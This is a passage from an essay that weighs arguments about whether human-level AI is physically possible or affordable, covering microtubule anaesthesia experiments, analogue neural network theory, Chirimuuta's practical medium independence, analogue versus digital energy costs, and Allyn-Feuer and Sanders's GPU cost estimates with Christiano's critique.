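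The sessions with the drug all came after those without it, so the rats may have grown partly used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this tolerance could account for at most 40 seconds of the delay. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain all of it. Four other rats, which never received the drug, also lasted 69 seconds longer by the end of about ten weeks of repeated sessions.

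A larger experiment on mice produced mixed results. Li, You and Martyn (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half the animals lost the reflex. Mice on epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, needed 0.75%, against 0.97% for untreated mice, so they were easier to anaesthetise, the opposite of the prediction. Another stabiliser, paclitaxel, had a small effect in the predicted direction (1.05% against 0.98%). A later paper from the laboratory behind the rat study, *Conscious active inference II*, describes the mouse study as dramatic confirmation that such drugs interact with isoflurane. The results support an interaction, but not a consistent delay.

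Isoflurane may work through targets other than microtubules. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (Kanaya, 2025) describes mice with a single change in a protein that controls calcium release inside cells. The change made the protein insensitive to isoflurane, and the mice were harder to anaesthetise. An anaesthetic can have several targets, so this doesn't rule out microtubules.

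Other researchers have looked for quantum effects in microtubules outside the body. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, a 2023 study, energy from absorbed light travelled 6.6 nanometres along isolated microtubules. The distance fell to about 5.7 nanometres when the researchers added either of two anaesthetics. In 2024 another group reported that large networks of microtubules emit light cooperatively. According to Echternach, two reviews from 2026 leave open whether ordinary optics can explain such signals. Ma and Wang find that no quantum theory of consciousness yet meets their standards for physical feasibility, explanation and testing.

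Even if these experiments succeeded completely, most of Penrose's argument would remain untested, because none of them tests whether the brain does anything uncomputable. Khan and colleagues accept that theories without quantum effects could fit their results, since a drug that disturbs microtubules might simply disrupt transport inside the cell. And if quantum states in microtubules do matter for consciousness, a computer might still be able to simulate them.

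### Weights with infinitely many digits

A Turing machine works with separate symbols, whereas the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain vary continuously. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag worked out what a neural network could compute if its quantities were exact real numbers. Each unit in their networks outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, with sums below 0 replaced by 0 and sums above 1 replaced by 1. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if all the weights are ratios of whole numbers, and more if the weights can be any real numbers.

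The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. Imagine numbering all computer programs and choosing a weight whose digits are the values of the halting function: the first digit is 1 if the first program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, the second does the same for the second program, and so on. This number exists, but no Turing machine can calculate it. A network that has it as a weight can read the digits off one by one. It multiplies the number by ten, removes the digit in front of the decimal point, and repeats the process with what is left. After a thousand rounds it knows whether the thousandth program stops. (Siegelmann and Sontag's actual code leaves gaps between the possible values, so that simple units can tell the digits apart.)

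The network looks up whether a program stops rather than working it out. The answers have to be in the weight from the start, and the theorem doesn't show how they could get there. Every digit also has to be exact, because a weight accurate to a thousand digits contains only a thousand answers, which an ordinary computer could also store. If a synapse holds 4.7 bits, as estimated in the first section, it can store only four answers.

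In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that noise removes the extra power from analogue networks whose values stay within fixed limits. Even a very small amount of noise, if it blurs values smoothly, reduces such a network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. This happens because noise makes neighbouring values indistinguishable, so the network can reliably tell apart only a limited number of them. A finite automaton can check whether a string of brackets has an even length, but not whether the brackets match in strings of any length, because that requires counting without limit. A Turing machine can do this because its tape is endless.

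Maass and Sontag later showed that with common types of noise, such networks can't even do everything a finite automaton can. For example, they can't reliably detect whether a very long string began with a 0, because the noise eventually wipes out any trace of the first symbol.

Brains are noisy. Channels in the membrane open and close at random, and a spike often fails to release any neurotransmitter. Hagan and colleagues would welcome an uncomputable process in the brain, but they doubt that continuous quantities provide one at the synapse, because neurons release neurotransmitter in separate packets. A real computer is also a finite automaton, since its memory is limited, though it has an astronomical number of states. Maass and Orponen's theorem therefore gives brains no advantage in what they can compute, though analogue hardware might still use less energy for the same job.

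### Minds too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have a different objection, which needs neither new physics nor infinite precision. They call themselves strict materialists and don't claim that the brain's physics is uncomputable. They think AGI is impossible because nobody can ever obtain the right program. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argue that AGI would have to emulate how people behave in dialogue, but that there can be no mathematical model of this behaviour for a program to implement. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they allow that machines can partially emulate a mind, the way a forecast emulates the weather.

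The latest version, Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player who keeps going has about one win for every loss, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6), so that player loses about 5% a round.

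Machine learning relies on a related assumption, that the cases a model handles after training come from the same distribution as the sample it learned from. The usual mathematical guarantees hold only if this is true. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data don't capture, so the guarantees never apply. Simulating a brain from physics wouldn't help either, because it would require the equations for roughly 10^26 particles and their exact starting state, which nobody could measure. Even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one brain's history.

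Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantees, but a model can work without one. Whether it copes with new cases depends on what it has learned and how those cases differ, so it has to be tested. Some non-ergodic processes can also be analysed mathematically. A few lines of algebra show that a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth on each round of the gamble can expect it to grow by about 0.6% a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they say have no regular patterns to learn. But people manage to live among those systems, so there must be something in them to learn from.

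The more basic reply is that a machine can do a task without a model of the brain that usually does it. Two people can have a conversation without either having a mathematical model of the other. A machine that takes part needs to give good answers, but not the same ones a particular person would have given. Employers don't need it to predict a person's exact words, which may well be as hopeless as predicting the weather a year ahead.

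Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the problem is the task, because work in the open world keeps producing situations nobody has prepared for. They say human brains can respond suitably to these without any preparation, and define intelligence as this ability. But a brain is a finite system that has met only a sample of the world, and evolution and upbringing have prepared it over a long time. If a brain's limited experience is enough, we need a further reason to think that no machine's could be. Landgrebe and Smith offer only the supposed lack of a model, and don't identify anything that brains have and machines must lack.

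Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the tests that AI developers cite. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after it examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. These are good reasons to distrust that benchmark, but Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't show that the ability is missing.

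### What the arguments predict

Penrose's argument is hard to test. For any finite list of theorems, there is a program that prints their proofs, so no list of achievements could contradict him. The argument rules out only a single program that matches everything mathematicians could ever come to know, and it doesn't show that computers will fail at any particular task. An ordinary quantum computer would have the same limits as a digital one. A machine that used Penrose's gravitational collapse might escape them, and his reasoning doesn't require that machine to be alive.

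If brains had the power of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, people might be able to tell whether any given program stops, but there is no sign that they can. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem will run forever, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this. An analogue machine with exact weights would have the extra power too, but noise would remove it from any machine people could build.

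Landgrebe and Smith make the most testable prediction: machines will fail when they meet material unlike anything in their training data. Their argument applies equally to quantum and analogue machines, because it is about the lack of a model, not the hardware. AI systems have recently proved previously unproved conjectures, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle new problems. But mathematics is unusually orderly, so this is weaker evidence about jobs such as nursing or managing a building site, where the surroundings keep changing and much of the skill is physical.

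## The case that only living tissue can do it at a feasible cost

Chirimuuta argues that even if a computer could in principle do everything the brain does, nobody could afford to run it. Her argument, unlike Penrose's, doesn't depend on uncomputable physics.

### Two conditions for moving an ability to another material

Many philosophers call a substrate-independent process medium-independent. Morse code is an example. It depends only on the difference between short and long signals, so a lamp, a buzzer or a pencil will do. Digestion is the standard example of a process that isn't medium-independent. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, explains that digestion consists of specific chemical changes to specific substances, so other materials can't carry it out.

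This concept ignores cost. A process could count as medium-independent even if the alternative version needed, in Chirimuuta's phrase, "a data centre the size of Asia". She therefore proposes a stricter concept, practical medium independence. A system's abilities are practically medium-independent if they meet two conditions:

1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
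2. That same description is rich enough to account for all of the system's known abilities.

Living cells and silicon are fundamentally different materials in this sense. "Feasibly" means with resources that people could plausibly have, without unrealistic new technologies. The description can go down to every molecule, but more detail makes it harder to run. For the brain, she counts only cognitive abilities, so a machine doesn't have to maintain cell membranes.

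Meeting both conditions is much harder than meeting one. Today's artificial neural networks meet the first because they run on silicon, but according to Chirimuuta they fail the second because they omit the brain's chemistry and can reproduce only a few of its abilities. They also learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included the molecules might meet the second condition, but it would cost far too much to run. The brain passes the test only if some description between these extremes meets both conditions, and neuroscientists disagree about whether one exists. Chirimuuta mentions a 2018 study in which a very simple model of a circuit in the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

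Digital computers pass the test, and so do most analogue ones. For example, a mechanical computer that calculates integrals with a metal disc would work just as well with a rigid plastic one. Quantum computers probably fail the test, because no ordinary machine could match their speed. So a system can be practically medium-dependent without being alive.

### The resource argument

Nobody can check every possible description of the brain. Chirimuuta argues instead that evolution is unlikely to have produced a brain that passes the test. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

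1. Nervous systems are expensive to build and run, but large ones help animals survive, so evolution favoured brains that process a lot of information at low cost.
2. The cheapest way to process information in a material is to use as many of its physical properties as possible.
3. So the brain's abilities probably depend on a great many properties of living cells.
4. A description that is cheap to run in a very different material has to leave most of those properties out.
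5. It will therefore miss some of the brain's abilities, while a description that includes the properties will cost too much to run.
6. So only something very like living tissue can have all of the brain's abilities at a feasible cost.

She illustrates the second step with the example of a person signalling with one forearm. A digital code uses only two positions, so the arm conveys one bit. If the person uses the whole range of angles and an observer can distinguish 16 of them, the arm conveys four bits. The extra information comes from how this particular arm moves, so the code is hard to transfer to a different object.

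Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, makes the same point with a flock of sheep whose positions on a hillside carry messages. A farmer could confine the sheep to fixed paths with electric fences. Goats could then replace the sheep without changing the code, but the fences cost money and use electricity. Or the farmer could let the sheep roam, and the people sending and reading the messages could gradually adapt their code to how the sheep behave. This is cheaper and conveys more, but the code would stop working if goats replaced the sheep.

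Brains do seem to economise in this way. Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain uses local chemical reactions, which take little energy, while spikes, which take more, are for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Evolution also reuses what cells already have, and many of the brain's signalling pathways closely resemble those of ordinary metabolism. Chirimuuta claims only that a practically medium-independent brain would have been far less efficient, not that brains are as efficient as possible. Cells can't use every property for signalling, because they have to prevent electrical interference and unwanted chemical reactions.

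### Energy, chemistry and programmability

The philosopher Paul Thagard made the argument from energy in 2022. Chirimuuta reports him as arguing that even if thinking is a kind of computation, and so could in theory run on any material, some materials might need too much energy to run it. The energy needed almost certainly depends on the material, but we can't infer from this how much silicon would need, or whether anyone could supply it.

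The evidence about chemistry comes mainly from Cao (2022), *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. Putnam had conjectured that creatures with very different bodies share some mental states. Cao thinks this is much less likely given how many jobs each part of the brain does. The molecule ATP, for example, is a cell's main fuel, but neurons also use it as a signal. Astrocytes, one of the brain's non-neuronal cell types, directly control startle responses in fruit flies. A replacement for any part would have to do all of that part's jobs at the right speed. Chirimuuta adds that every neuron has a whole set of chemical sensors, and she sees no efficient way to reproduce them without the original chemistry.

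Cao points to the massive computation needed to simulate two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond. She argues that such differences in efficiency between real chemistry and its simulation can add up until a simulation becomes impossible in the time and space available. However, a modeller needs that much computation only to follow the molecules themselves. If only the overall effect of a reaction matters, an equation for how fast it happens will do, and this takes vastly less computation. So the amount of computation needed depends mostly on how much of the molecular detail affects thinking.

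In *The brain-machine disanalogy*, Conrad (1989) argued that the main difference between brains and computers is that brains can evolve and computers can be programmed. People can reprogram a computer without rebuilding it only because its hardware follows fixed rules and the rest of its physics doesn't affect the computation. Organisms can change their physical structure, and evolution can discover new physical interactions to compute with. A programmable machine could simulate this process, but too inefficiently to match an organism's cognitive abilities. Conrad also thought that people could in principle build efficient, adaptable machines that are not programmable, so his argument doesn't rule out all machines made of non-living material.

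### What analogue and digital circuits cost

Engineering research also supports the idea that using more of a material's physics saves energy. *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) compared the resources that analogue and digital circuits need. In Chirimuuta's summary, analogue circuits can use far less energy and far fewer components, but noise affects digital circuits much less. Which type needs fewer resources therefore depends on how precise the answer has to be.

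A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an analogue circuit stores a number as the voltage on a capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. Heat makes the voltage fluctuate by about √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature and *C* is the size of the capacitor. For a precision of *B* bits, the circuit has to divide its voltage range *V* into 2^*B* steps. The fluctuations are no larger than one step if *C* is at least *kT* × 4^*B* / *V*². Charging the capacitor takes energy *CV*², so the minimum energy is

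*E* = *kT* × 4^*B*

Each extra bit multiplies this energy by four. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, gives the same rule for analogue circuits limited by heat noise. The energy needed for digital multiplication rises more slowly. A simple digital multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so multiplying two *B*-bit numbers takes about *B*² small operations, and doubling the number of bits only quadruples the energy.

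Murmann cites 75 femtojoules (75 × 10^-15 joules) for one 16-bit digital multiplication and addition on an older generation of chip. The table shows this figure scaled by *B*² alongside the analogue minimum at room temperature.

| Precision | Analogue minimum (femtojoules) | Digital estimate (femtojoules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits | 0.001 | 5 |
| 8 bits | 0.27 | 19 |
| 12 bits | 69 | 42 |
| 16 bits | 18,000 | 75 |

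At 8 bits of precision, the minimum energy for an analogue operation is about 70 times lower than the energy a digital one uses, but at 16 bits it is about 240 times higher. If a synapse holds 4.7 bits, brains work in the range where analogue methods use less energy.

Real analogue circuits use much more energy than this minimum, partly because they have to convert signals to and from digital form. Murmann finds that analogue circuits can be better than digital ones below about 8 bits, and that a few femtojoules per operation is feasible at 4 bits, about the same as the digital estimate in the table. Analogue circuits save more energy by moving less data. Memory access raises the total for an 8-bit digital operation to between 150 and 200 femtojoules. An analogue array can keep the weights where it uses them and add up the results as electric charge or current on a shared wire.

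All of this supports the claim that exploiting a material's physics can save energy, but it doesn't show that the material has to be alive. Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient method is a mixture of analogue and digital, spread over many wires, and that the brain probably works this way. Engineers can use the same principle in silicon. Sarpeshkar built an electronic version of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that analyses sound, for a doctoral thesis, *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (1997). It used less than half a milliwatt, while the living cochlea uses an estimated few tens of microwatts, so the chip needed perhaps 10 to 25 times as much power. It also handled a smaller range of loudness, six orders of magnitude instead of twelve. Living tissue was clearly better, but not by enough to make the electronic version unaffordable. The cochlea is much simpler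 than the cortex, though, so the gap could be larger for the brain as a whole.

### Whether the brain's computations depend on their medium

Piccinini, the philosopher of computation, holds that all computation, including the brain's, is medium-independent. He argues that the rate and timing of spikes are the features that matter. These are similar whether the brain is processing sound, sight or touch, and a silicon circuit could produce the same patterns. He and Neal Anderson also cite the success of artificial networks that model the visual system.

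Chirimuuta replies that spikes can't be separated from chemistry, because a spike releases a neurotransmitter at its destination, and the neurotransmitter's effect depends on the shapes of particular molecules. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* adds that nobody has ruled out neurotransmitters being part of the brain's code. If some of them are, perhaps not everything the brain does in thinking is computation, or perhaps some computation depends on its medium. But the lack of proof that neurotransmitters are irrelevant is not evidence that a machine needs them.

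The philosopher Zoe Drayson thinks objections based on brain chemistry misunderstand the claim. She accepts that the properties of neurons affect how they process information. But in her view, computing means implementing a formal system, a set of abstract rules that don't depend on any particular material. Piccinini similarly distinguishes a computation from its implementation, and says only the implementation depends on the material. Evolution could therefore have found a very efficient way to implement a computation that chips can also perform.

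Chirimuuta answers that we have little reason to think the brain implements a formal system. Engineers designed computers to implement one, but brains evolved without any such design. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, distinguishes two easily confused kinds of abstract description. One is a mathematical object, and the other describes a real thing but leaves out details. A railway map leaves out almost everything about the trains, and the trains don't work by following it. Likewise, a simplified model can predict some of what a brain does without being the rules the brain runs on.

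The dispute has little bearing on cost. Even if Drayson is right that the brain's computations are medium-independent, performing them in silicon could still be prohibitively expensive.

### A proof that does not depend on the material

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They imagine a developer who has examples of human behaviour and must find a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They prove that no practical method can do this in general, assuming that certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. As Chirimuuta explains, this kind of analysis gives the resources an algorithm needs in any medium, so it cannot show that neurons have an advantage over silicon. The main rebuttal is that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the behaviour to be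 learned. A general method has to cope with patterns that are extremely hard to learn, but human behaviour may not be one of them. Real learning systems also have built-in biases that make some patterns easier for them to find. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour precisely and showing that it is hard to learn for the systems people actually use.

### Whether cheap tissue means unaffordable silicon

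Even if brains use little energy, their abilities may not depend on many fine details of their cells. Neurons work in noisy conditions and constantly replace their proteins, yet people keep their memories and skills. If thinking depended on every molecular detail, it would be very fragile. Chirimuuta herself wrote, in a 2018 review that Cao quotes, that living systems keep functioning through constant disturbance, and that the important patterns survive changes in the parts, much as a tornado keeps its shape. A simplified description might capture such patterns. She could answer that only living material can maintain them, but she would need evidence beyond the brain's low energy use.

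Brains and chips are both inefficient at imitating each other. A person doing one calculation a minute by hand would need about 60 million years to reproduce one second of a Rubin chip's 64-bit arithmetic, but people can still play chess, as chips do. Similarly, we can't judge how well a chip can write a contract from how hard it is for the chip to imitate a neuron.

Engineers can also exploit silicon's properties, such as its speed. Chirimuuta suggests that today's AI models may also be medium-dependent in practice, because they can only feasibly run on specialised hardware. If so, the material matters for both brains and AI, and living tissue and silicon may each be the best material for the way their own systems work.

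Silicon might even be able to imitate some of the chemistry directly. According to *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014), electrons flow through transistors kept below their switching voltage under laws remarkably similar to those for molecules in chemical reactions. An analogue circuit might therefore reproduce the course of a reaction without a digital computer calculating it step by step. This wouldn't solve the whole problem, since a neuron also has to recognise many different molecules. Most brain-inspired chips so far imitate only neurons' spikes.

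Evolution also had a much tighter energy budget than companies do, because an animal has to find enough food to power its brain, while a company can buy electricity. A brain that used 1,000 times as much power as ours would need 17 kilowatts, which no animal could supply. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, though, the electricity would cost only $1.70 an hour. At 100,000 times the power, it would cost $170 an hour, more than most workers earn, and at a billion times, $1.7 million an hour. Even without counting the price of the chips, the electricity for a computer far less efficient than a brain could be affordable or hopelessly expensive, depending on how large the gap is.

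Chirimuuta gives one reason to expect a very large factor. She says that networks with billions of simple units use so much energy that only the richest technology companies can afford them, and she infers that adding realistic biology at that scale would make them impossible to run. But if some companies can afford the simple networks, those networks are feasible by her definition. Whether the biologically detailed ones are feasible depends on how much detail they need and what it costs, and she gives no figure for either.

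### Whether a machine needs all of the brain's abilities

The second condition requires a description to account for every known cognitive ability. Chirimuuta includes it because any model can match a few of a system's abilities, so calling such a model equivalent to the system would be trivial. The condition is reasonable for judging a claim to have built a brain in silicon, but too strict for judging whether a machine can do people's work.

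The requirement also becomes less clear as her argument goes on. She first sets aside the brain's non-cognitive functions, but later argues that if the brain is practically medium-dependent, there is no clear line between its cognitive and non-cognitive properties. It is then unclear which effects of the brain's chemistry a machine may leave out. Tiredness, for example, changes how people think, but employers would have no reason to pay extra for it in a machine.

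Cao similarly limits her doubts, mainly to the full set of states and processes that make up a mind in everyday life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer properties matter and there have already been striking successes. She also distinguishes a process from its result. People can understand a chess program's move whether it appears on a screen or is spoken aloud, but this doesn't show that the thinking behind the move is medium-independent. This is a good point about minds, but someone who only wants a chess opponent needs only the moves.

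The harder question is how many abilities a job requires. A nurse has to notice that a patient looks worse, calm a frightened relative and handle equipment safely, often within a few minutes. Machines that are each good at one of these things might not be able to do a nurse's job together. If many jobs depend on most human abilities working together, Chirimuuta's strict requirement would be closer to what employers need. We can't tell from her argument how many jobs are like this.

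The choice of standard also explains how people can reach opposite conclusions about the same machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a *Nature* commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues from other fields. They argue that some existing AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, provided we don't insist on a specifically human kind of intelligence. Chirimuuta could accept this and keep her conclusion, which is only about human-like AGI, including consciousness and understanding, and allows for alien forms of intelligence.

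Even for human-like AGI, she leaves open the possibility of a breakthrough in bioengineering or in new kinds of non-living computer. She considers synthetic biology the most promising route, though it is currently unrealistic to attempt because of the technical challenges. She also says that researchers still have to make the energy estimates. They would need to work out how much computation it takes to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in one neural circuit. They could then tell how large the shortfall is, and whether analogue or quantum computers might make it up.

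## The case that human-level AI will cost more than human workers

Chirimuuta does not estimate what a digital brain would cost, but Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders do. Neither of the two is a sceptic about AI in general. When they wrote in 2023, Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They were entering an Open Philanthropy contest about the likelihood of AGI by 2043. Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

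"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" splits the question into ten steps, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiplies them to get 0.4%. The first two steps are that researchers invent the necessary algorithms (60%) and that AGIs can learn jobs faster than people do (40%). The third step, which is the least likely, is that running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent (16%). The other steps cover robots, chip production, and avoiding delays from regulation, war and other disruptions.

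### From a brain to a million dollars an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI may be as different from a brain as an aeroplane is from a bird, but they consider the brain the best starting point for an estimate. They begin with a 2020 calculation by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra assumed that the brain's 10^15 synapses each pass on about one spike a second, and that each spike is equivalent to one FLOP. This gives 10^15 FLOP/s, which she often raised to 10^16 to be safe.

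They multiply this by about 1,000 because a real neuron is more complicated than an artificial one. They then multiply it by about 100 because a neuron can fire 100 times a second, and each time computation is needed to determine whether it fires. They argue that counting only the spikes is like measuring the size of a file by counting only the 1s. The result is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Researchers dispute both adjustments because they disagree about how much of what a neuron does matters for thinking.

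Allyn-Feuer and Sanders priced the computing power for AGI using NVIDIA's H100, then the company's newest AI chip. It could do about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at best, and they assumed 10^15 in practice. The cheapest cloud company they found charged $4.76 an hour for one, but they assumed that a very large customer would pay $2.50. An AGI that needed 10^20 FLOP/s would use 100,000 of these chips and cost $250,000 an hour. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it would use a million chips and cost $2.5 million an hour. They summarise this range as roughly $1 million an hour.

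Reaching $25 would mean cutting that cost by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. They require a factor of at least 100,000 because the $25 also has to pay for training and, in physical jobs, a robot body. In one of their examples, running the AI, training it and providing the body each cost about $8 an hour.

Training could be very expensive. If an AGI had to learn for 30 years, as many professionals do, it would compute for about a billion seconds. At 10^21 FLOP/s, that comes to 10^30 FLOP, or about $700 billion at 2023 prices. Another method gives a figure up to 100,000 times higher. But spread over 70 billion hours of work, about what 35 million full-time employees do in a year, $700 billion adds $10 to the cost of each hour.

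Cheaper chips wouldn't be enough on their own, because the electricity would still cost too much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that an H100 with its cooling and other equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts on average, which costs 10 cents an hour. An AGI running on a million H100s would cost $100,000 an hour in electricity, even if the chips were free. A hundred million such AGIs would need about as much power as the Earth receives from the sun.

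### How they arrived at 16%

From NVIDIA's A100 in 2020 to its H100 in 2023, the computing a dollar could buy grew by about 27% a year. Fifteen more years at that rate would bring a 38-fold improvement, and the remaining five years would go to building enough chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that progress in chip-making was slowing but that chip designs could still improve. They gave a 98% chance of at least a 10-fold improvement in cost, 48% for 100-fold, 8% for 1,000-fold and 2% for 10,000-fold.

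The other three or four orders of magnitude therefore have to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain. They saw good arguments for and against this. Evolution has had a very long time to make brains efficient, and first versions of a technology are usually wasteful. On the other hand, a few thousand transistors can do arithmetic that takes a person billions of neurons. AI also learns from words and records, which are far more compact than the raw sights and sounds a child must interpret.

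They couldn't say which effect would be larger, so they divided the possibilities into ten ranges, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more, and gave each a 10% chance. The table shows how these probabilities combine with the hardware forecast to give a probability of 16%.

| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | Chance of this range | Hardware improvement that brings the cost below $25 | Chance of that improvement | Combined chance |
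| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 or more | 60% | More than 10,000-fold | About 0% | About 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 15.6% |

The low total comes mostly from the bottom row, which has 60% of the probability and where no improvement they consider realistic would be enough. The result is also sensitive to rounding. An AGI that needs 10^17 FLOP/s would cost exactly $25 an hour after a 10-fold improvement, and they count this as a failure. Counting all such ties as successes would raise the total to about 25%. But excluding them is reasonable if the $25 also has to cover training and robots.

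### Turning FLOP/s into dollars

Anyone can redo this calculation with a different brain estimate or newer prices:

cost per hour = (FLOP/s needed ÷ usable FLOP/s per chip) × hourly price of a chip

Chips rarely reach their advertised speed, and the proportion they do reach is called utilisation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of 10^15 for the H100's usable speed is 25% of the advertised speed of its fastest low-precision mode. Halving the utilisation would double the cost of the same computation.

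Companies still rent out H100s. In mid-October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74 and 25% utilisation, the formula gives these costs:

| FLOP/s needed | H100s | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 | 0.1 | $0.27 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 |
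| 10^17 | 100 | $274 |
| 10^21 | 1,000,000 | $2.74 million |

Using Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, a machine that needed as much computation as a brain would already cost about a ninth of $25 an hour. Using Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, it would cost over 100,000 times that $25. The break-even point is about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and a 100-fold improvement in hardware would raise it to about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

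Using a newer chip makes little difference to the cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts NVIDIA's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, about 3.5 times the price of an H100. If a B200 does between two and five times as much useful arithmetic as an H100, 10^15 FLOP/s costs between $1.90 and $4.76 an hour.

Rental prices also depend on how scarce chips are. An index from the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, shows the price of renting an H100 falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely changing up to March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that chips were very hard to find early that year. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) shows the median advertised price for the newest generation of chips more than doubling in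 two years, from $2.12 to $5.45. But by late November sellers had more capacity than they could rent out, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

These price swings could change the answer by a factor of two or three, while the brain estimates in the table differ by a factor of ten million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the hardware and electricity for an H100 cost about $1 an hour over five years, so its rent can't stay far below that for long.

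The same is true of their 16%. Because each order-of-magnitude range has a 10% chance, lowering the brain estimate by one order of magnitude adds ten percentage points. Lowering it by five, to Cotra's 10^15 to 10^16, gives 66% with the rest of the method unchanged. All ten steps have to succeed, so their overall forecast would still be only about 1.6% if the other nine probabilities stayed the same. It would probably be somewhat higher, since AGIs that need fewer chips also make the chip production step easier.

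### What critics said at the time

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the paper when it came out. He was most sceptical of the cost step because he thought existing AI was already much too good for the brain estimate to be a useful guide. The estimate implied that matching the brain's visual system would take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet machines equalled people on a range of measurable perception tasks. It also implied that robot controllers with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons would be less competent than a tiny worm, but they seemed about as competent as insects.

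Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer didn't think AGI had to simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already far better than people at some tasks. They used the brain only as a starting point for their estimate and put a very wide range around it. Christiano accepted that the paper had considered machines much more efficient than brains, and withdrew his complaint that it hadn't. He still thought the range was in the wrong place.

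Christiano used driving to challenge Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates. Their probabilities implied less than a 15% chance that anyone could match a whole brain with 10^17 FLOP/s by 2043. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, as Christiano supposed, 10^16 FLOP/s should probably be too little for it. Self-driving cars used about 10^14, so he asked why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders weren't shocked that the cars worked at all.

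Sanders called this an excellent argument but wasn't persuaded. He answered that if driving takes 1% of a brain, their method would predict 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, give or take four orders of magnitude. The actual figure of 10^14 is at the bottom of that range, which he found surprising but not stunning. He added that self-driving cars in 2023 were still worse than people at handling unfamiliar places and odd situations, such as a firefighter waving traffic past a burning car. Handling these as well as people do might take 100 times as much of the brain as driving a familiar route.

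I think Christiano made the stronger argument. A range from 10^14 to 10^23 is wide enough to fit almost any result, and when the result is at the bottom edge, the natural response is to lower the range. Sanders's point about robustness is a reason not to lower it all the way to that result, since doing part of a task with little compute doesn't show that the rest would also take little.

Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate a little. A neuron that can fire 100 times a second may not convey that much information, and somebody might find a smaller network that imitates a neuron equally well. It might also take many real synapses to imitate one artificial neuron. He thought such arguments could lower the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which would raise the probability from 16% to between 26% and 36%. Another critic objected that the paper treats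 10^20 to 10^21 as known, and guessed that allowing for the authors' own uncertainty would double or triple the probability.

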